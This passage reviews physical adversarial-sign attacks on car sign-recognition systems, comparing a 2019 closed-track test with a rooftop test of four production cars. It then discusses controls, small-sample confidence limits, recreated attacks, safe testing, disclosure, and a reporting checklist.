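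### The 2019 test on a closed track

A closed track allows road speeds without other traffic. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested printed speed-limit signs at the SMART Range, a test site in Israel's Negev desert. They drove a car with a production sign-recognition system past altered and normal signs for several laps, varying its position in the lane and its speed, which ranged from 30 to 70 km/h (19 to 43 mph). The test lasted several hours, so the light changed too.

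They read the system's output from the car's internal data network and sorted its reactions into four groups:

| Reaction to an altered sign | How the study counted it |
| --- | --- |
| The system read the original speed limit | Failure |
| The system read the false limit that the researchers intended | Success |
| The system did not react | Failure |
| The system froze for about a minute | Success |

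About 40% of the altered signs succeeded, and those worked on almost every lap. The researchers knew nothing about the system's internals, so this is strong evidence that black-box attacks can transfer to a production system at road speeds.

The 40% is the success rate of a selected group of signs, not of altered signs in general. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 designs, screened them on a different recognition model, and printed a smaller selection of the about 100 that passed. Before the screening, they had expected fewer than 5% of such attacks to transfer. Readers need both the number of designs and the number of printed signs to interpret the 40%.

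The result is also narrower than the title's claim to have fooled a real car. The attack fooled the sign-recognition system of one unnamed car while a person drove it. The study didn't test whether the car would have changed its speed in response.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested more cars, but at a much lower speed. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tested on the roof of a parking structure, where the speed limit was 5 mph. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to normally detect it. They did all runs on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 p.m. and used a light meter to keep the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.

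The three published hiding attacks, each prepared on two models, gave six altered versions of each sign. C2 recognises both types of sign and the other three cars recognise only one each, so there are five car-sign pairs and, with six versions of each sign, 30 combinations.

| Car and sign | Normal sign displayed | Attack combinations | Combinations that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 6 | 0 |
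| C2, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 6 | 2 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 6 | 0 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 6 | 0 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 6 | 0 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. With only three runs each, the confidence limits for any single combination are wide. In the benign control, the cars displayed the normal signs in all 15 runs.

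The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, compared with 6.67% in the rooftop test, but the two figures measure different things. The papers counted errors by public detection models, while the rooftop test counted whole approaches on which the car failed to display the sign. When Wang, Xie and colleagues measured transfer to six public models, the attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average. After they accounted for sign memory, the estimate fell to 12.6%. Much of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may therefore come from the change of measure rather than from better detectors in production cars.

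Poor reproduction of the attacks is a less likely explanation. None of the original teams had published their code, so the researchers recreated all three attacks. On the models and distances used in the original papers, two of the recreated attacks came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the third did better, at 84.5% compared with the published 60.5%. One of the three attacks had previously worked on an unidentified production car, but it failed on all four cars here.

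Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high. They tested four car models but name five to keep the tested cars anonymous, and they count all sales from all five brands. They therefore include a brand they didn't test and assume that every model from a brand uses the same system.

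#### Comparing the two production-car tests

| | 2019 track test | Rooftop test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | One, unnamed | Four, from a published list of five |
| Speed | 30–70 km/h (19–43 mph) | 8 km/h (5 mph) |
| Light | Changed over several hours | 25,000–30,000 lux |
| Signs | Speed limits | Stop signs and 25 mph limits |
| Selection before the test | Best designs out of about 1,500 | Three published attacks, each prepared on two models |
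| What counted as success | A false limit or a frozen system | No display of the sign when needed |
| Result | About 40% of printed signs | 2 of 30 combinations |

The results are compatible. The 2019 test shows that a team can find attacks that work on a particular car by screening many designs. The rooftop test shows that published attacks, used without such a search, rarely work on several cars. The 2019 attacks were also meant to change the number on a sign, while the rooftop attacks were meant to hide the sign.

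The studies' definitions of success also partly conflict. If the car failed to react to an altered speed-limit sign, the 2019 study counted the attack as a failure, but the rooftop study would have counted it as a success. By the rooftop study's definition, the 2019 success rate could therefore have been higher than 40%.

#### What a test at 5 mph leaves open

At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera running at 20 frames per second captures almost 450 images in that time. At 35 mph, the car covers the same distance in just over three seconds and the camera captures 64 images. An attack meant to hide a sign therefore had to last about seven times as long on the rooftop as it would on a city street, and the car had far more chances to detect the sign.

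The SysHA formula for cars with sign memory shows how large this effect could be. If the car needs one second to register a sign, the formula gives the sticker attack in the earlier example a success rate of about 10% at 25 mph and about 0.001% at 5 mph. The formula assumes each second is independent of the next, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, some of the 28 combinations that failed on the rooftop might work at normal speeds.

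The slow approach made the test harder in this respect for the two that succeeded, because the sign had to stay hidden for longer than it would at 35 mph. But a faster car also shakes more, and its images blur more in bends, so the result could still change in either direction at that speed.

The driver's display also couldn't show whether a car would brake. A late detection would hardly matter at 5 mph, because a car can stop in less than half a metre at that speed. A car that compares signs with a stored map might behave differently on a roof, where the map probably shows no junction or speed limit.

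The narrow range of light made the runs comparable, but it also left dusk, rain, headlights and low sun untested. Testing one car with all 14 signs took more than two hours, partly because someone had to change the sign and drive the car back to the start each time. The researchers calculated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. A tester who wants more runs can spread them over several days, at the same hour each day, and alternate normal and altered signs.

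### Safety and disclosure

An altered sign is dangerous to anyone who drives past it using a system it fools. Wang, Xie and colleagues kept other vehicles and people off the roof during the tests and placed the signs where nobody could see them from a public road. Keeping the signs out of view matters even in tests at walking pace, because a car on a nearby street could detect them. Normal test signs need the same care, since a stop sign on a roof could make a passing car brake.

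Tests at higher speeds need more protection. Morgulis and colleagues used a dedicated track for their runs at up to 70 km/h. In the LiDAR tests by Sato and colleagues, the vehicle that drove itself went no faster than 15 km/h and hit an inflatable obstacle. Mohan and colleagues did not let the attacked models control the car, which is the safest arrangement for a first test on a full-size vehicle.

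After the rooftop tests, Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars, including those whose cars had resisted every attack, and agreed with the companies to keep the exact models anonymous. This gives the maker of C2 time to fix the problem before others can exploit it. However, owners can't tell whether their car is affected, and other researchers can't easily check whether a later software update has fixed the problem.

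## Counting runs, setting controls and reading a low success rate

Wang, Xie and colleagues could attribute C2's failures to the altered signs because the car had displayed a normal stop sign in all three control runs. Many published success rates come without a control, so readers can't tell how many of the errors the attack caused.

### Subtracting the errors that happen anyway

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested earlier attacks in their 2023 stop-sign study. Of these, the sticker pattern RP2 had the highest frame-level success rate, 71.2% against the YOLO v2 detector. But YOLO v2 also missed a clean sign in 66.4% of frames, so the pattern added only 4.8 percentage points. Both rates are averages over the same nine distance bands.

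Even the 4.8-point difference overstates the pattern's effect. The band between 5 and 4 metres accounts for 4.6 of those points, because YOLO v2 found every clean sign there but missed the patterned one in 41.8% of frames. That band is one metre long and the other eight are five metres each, but the average counts all nine equally. A car at constant speed would record only a fifth as many frames in the short band as in each of the others. Weighting the bands by length gives miss rates of 74.1% with the pattern and 72.9% without it, a difference of 1.2 points.

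Between 20 and 10 metres, YOLO v2 detected the patterned sign 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the clean one. Chance could explain gaps this small, because neighbouring video frames are so alike that 400 of them contain far less information than 400 separate photographs.

The next table gives the same calculation for all five pairings of an earlier attack with a detector.

| Detector and pattern | Reported miss rate | Added by the pattern | Added, bands weighted by length |
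| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% | 4.8 points | 1.2 points |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 53.1% | 8.6 points | 8.8 points |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% | 14.9 points | 15.5 points |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 5.2 points | 5.7 points |

RP2 has the highest reported success rate but adds the least to the miss rate for clean signs. This doesn't mean the pattern is weak. YOLO v2 found no clean signs beyond 20 metres, and a pattern can't hide a sign the detector has already missed, so the test could show only a small effect. A tester who finds a clean-sign miss rate of 66% should change the detector or the camera before judging the pattern.

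Testers also need a harmless substitute, such as the patch of random noise that Wong and colleagues used, because testing with a clean sign doesn't show whether any odd object in the same place would have caused the error.

The timing of the control matters too. For its small-vehicle tests, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* compared computing time during an attack with that in the first five seconds of the same run, which removes differences in battery charge and track condition between runs. For steering, it compared attacked runs with separate runs without an attack, because the attack always began after five seconds, when the vehicle might have reached a bend and steered differently anyway.

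### What three or ten runs can show

An attack that fails in every run may still have a success rate well above zero. With *n* failures in *n* independent runs, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. If the attack succeeds in every run, the corresponding lower limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/*n*).

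| Number of runs | All fail: true success rate could be up to | All succeed: true success rate is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

The 63% limit is the success rate at which an attack would fail three times in a row in only 5% of tests (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A higher rate would make three failures even less likely. If testers always calculate the limit this way, the true rate will lie above it in at most 5% of tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 63%.

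A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ *n*. For three runs it gives 100%, which rules nothing out. Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023) found in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* that e^(−3/*n*) is a better approximation of the lower limit when all runs succeed. For three runs it gives 37%, the same as the exact formula after rounding.

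Three successes are therefore enough to justify warning a manufacturer, but three failures aren't enough to call a car safe.

Comparisons between two settings also need enough runs. Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking rate. With a five-frame tracker, the car crossed the stop line in five of ten runs with gentle braking and in none of ten with hard braking. If braking made no difference, all five crossings would fall in the gentle-braking group only 1.6% of the time. With a six-frame tracker, the car crossed in two of ten runs with gentle braking and again in none with hard braking. Both crossings would fall in the gentle-braking group by chance 24% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that braking mattered.

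Percentages without counts can hide these problems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports that one type of attack failed to take full effect in 3.2% of trials. The study ran ten trials per configuration, so the lowest nonzero rate for a single configuration is 10%, and the 3.2% must refer to a larger count.

The formulas also assume the runs are independent. Wong and colleagues repeated their stopping test against one driving program three times and got the same result each time. A simulator can repeat a run almost exactly, and if nothing varied between the three runs, they provide little more evidence than one.

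Wang, Luo and colleagues started each of their ten runs from a different position and drew the detector's misses at random. But all ten runs used miss rates from the same videos of the same printed sign. Another thousand simulated runs would give a more precise violation rate for that print in that light, but wouldn't show how the rate changes with a different print or different lighting.

### When every run ends the same way

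In the rooftop test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, each of the 30 combinations of attack, preparation model, car and sign gave the same result in all three runs. The researchers argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because the usual tests divide by the standard deviation, which is zero when results don't vary. They add that such results match the hypothesis perfectly, so further tests are unnecessary.

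It's true that some common formulas break down in this case. The textbook 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured over *n* runs is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If all runs fail, *p* is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies certainty even after only three runs. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends exact or Bayesian methods, which avoid this problem, for samples of fewer than about 20 to 40 trials. NIST's statistics handbook also describes exact intervals for very small samples. For three failures in three runs, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the success rate, and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives 53%.

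Three failures in three runs are consistent with many success rates, including zero. An attack that works 20% of the time would fail all three runs in 51% of tests. Even one that works 51.6% of the time, the average transfer rate in the original papers, would do so in 11% of tests.

Wang, Xie and colleagues make the better argument that each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign. A failed attack on a whole approach is stronger evidence than a failed attack on one photograph. But all the frames of an approach share the same print, light and path, and the driver's display shows only one result per run.

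The 30 combinations together support the researchers better than any single one does. A combination with a true success rate of 50% would give three identical results only a quarter of the time, so getting them in all 30 combinations suggests that most of the true rates were close to either 0% or 100% under those conditions. On C1, C3 and C4, none of the 54 attacked runs succeeded. This puts the upper limit for the average success rate on those three cars at 5.4%, although a single combination could still have a much higher rate.

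The overall success rate of 6.67% is also less certain than it would be with 90 independent runs. The three runs of each combination always agreed, so the test is closer to 30 independent results than to 90. Six successes in 90 independent runs would give an upper limit of 13% on the success rate, while two in 30 give about 20%.

The practical reasons for stopping at three runs are more convincing. Three runs with each of the 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would have taken at least ten hours, with the light changing during that time. The researchers considered an indoor site with controlled light, but they knew of no earlier study in the field that had used one and weren't sure it would represent outdoor conditions. Earlier tests on production cars had tried each attack only once, so three runs was an improvement.

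The tests could have used more than 3 runs per sign without going as high as 30, though. The two time estimates imply a little over a minute per run and about five minutes per sign change. At that pace, ten runs per sign would take roughly four hours per car, or two afternoons. If all ten failed, the upper limit on the success rate would fall from 63% to 26%.

### Imperfect copies of earlier attacks

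A recreated attack may fail because it was recreated incorrectly. Wang, Xie and colleagues consulted the designers of RP2, SIB and FTE when they recreated the three attacks. The table compares the recreated attacks' frame-level success rates with the published ones, both on the original models and after transfer to other models.

| Attack | Original model, published | Original model, recreated | Other models, published | Other models, recreated |
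| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

None of the copies was weak on the original models, but the 24-point gap for SIB shows that its copy isn't the same attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that differences in settings and real-world data are the most likely causes.

The transfer rates in the last two columns match less closely. The FTE copy performed almost exactly like the original on its own model, but its transfer rate was 35.7%, compared with 89.8% for the original. The order of the three attacks also reversed, with RP2 going from the worst transfer rate to the best. The published and recreated rates come from different target models, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, a copy that matches the original attack on its own model won't necessarily transfer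 as well.

Two studies from the same research group show how much versions of the same attack can differ. In 2023, SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in about 30% of frames within 30 metres, averaged over six distance bands. That test used sign images from the pattern's designers. In the later study, the group recreated the pattern itself, and SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 87.1% of frames over almost the same range. For FTE on YOLO v5, the rate rose from about 12% to 47.5%, although the group had recreated the pattern both times.

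A difference this large could reverse the result for the whole vehicle. In the 2023 simulation, the car stopped from 30 mph because YOLO v3 found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres, just before the last braking point. YOLO v3 found the later version in only 0.8% of frames at that distance and in none between 30 and 20 metres. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one detection in the seven or so frames between 20 and 15 metres is 5.5%, so the simulated car would probably have crossed the line. This is only a calculation, because the later study included no braking test, but it means the 2023 result of no violations applies to the signs the researchers printed, and perhaps not to SIB in general.

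### What a low success rate leaves open

Suppose an attack works in every run at dusk and never in nine other conditions. Its success rate averaged over the ten conditions is 10%. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs makes sense for an ordinary fault, but an attacker can wait for dusk. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues mark some of the steps from a detection error to a planning error as possible only in certain scenes, and an attacker can also look for such a scene. A tester should therefore report the success rate for each condition separately.

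Picking out the worst condition can overstate an attack's success rate there, because a high result may be due to chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 10% in every condition and a tester makes three runs in each of 20 conditions, there is a 43% chance that at least one condition will show two or more successes. The tester should repeat the worst condition with new runs and report those separately from the runs used to select it.

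A low rate per vehicle can also add up, because a sign stays in place while traffic passes. If each car has a success rate *p* and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the attack affects at least one of *N* cars is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that the attack affects at least one car is 63% for 100 cars and 95% for 300. A tester would need 299 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. These figures assume that outcomes are independent, but cars of the same model in the same light will tend to react alike. The average is still ten affected cars in every thousand, but all ten may pass within the same half hour of low sun. Not all of them will crash, because a driver may notice the sign or the junction may be empty.

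An average over several products may not match the result for any of them. The 6.67% from the rooftop test combines results from four cars. Three resisted every attack, while the fourth, C2, missed the stop sign in all six runs with two of the altered versions. Only two of the four cars recognise stop signs, so those two versions worked on one of the two cars they could have affected.

A low success rate for published attacks does not mean that later attacks will also fail. In the 2023 study, Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned attacks to account for the whole vehicle, and the new versions raised the rate of stop-line violations by about 70 percentage points on average.

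### A checklist for reporting or reviewing a test

Gupta and Passerone leave standard test protocols to future research, so for now each team decides what to report. A reader should be able to answer these questions from the write-up:

- Which vehicle, software version, tracker settings, speed and braking rate did the test use?
- What counted as success, and did the testers decide this before the first run?
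- How often did the same error occur with a normal sign at the same place, at the same distances and in the same light?
- Did a harmless object in the same position cause the error too?
- How many runs and how many successes were there in each condition, and what are the 95% limits?
- What changed between runs, and what stayed the same?
- Was the attack physically present, or did software add it to the sensor data?
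- If the testers recreated an earlier attack, how did their copy score in the original test?
- How many designs, places and conditions did they try before choosing the ones they report?
- Are there separate results for each product and condition, with new runs for the worst one?
- Do the logs show at which stage of the driving software each failed attack stopped having an effect?
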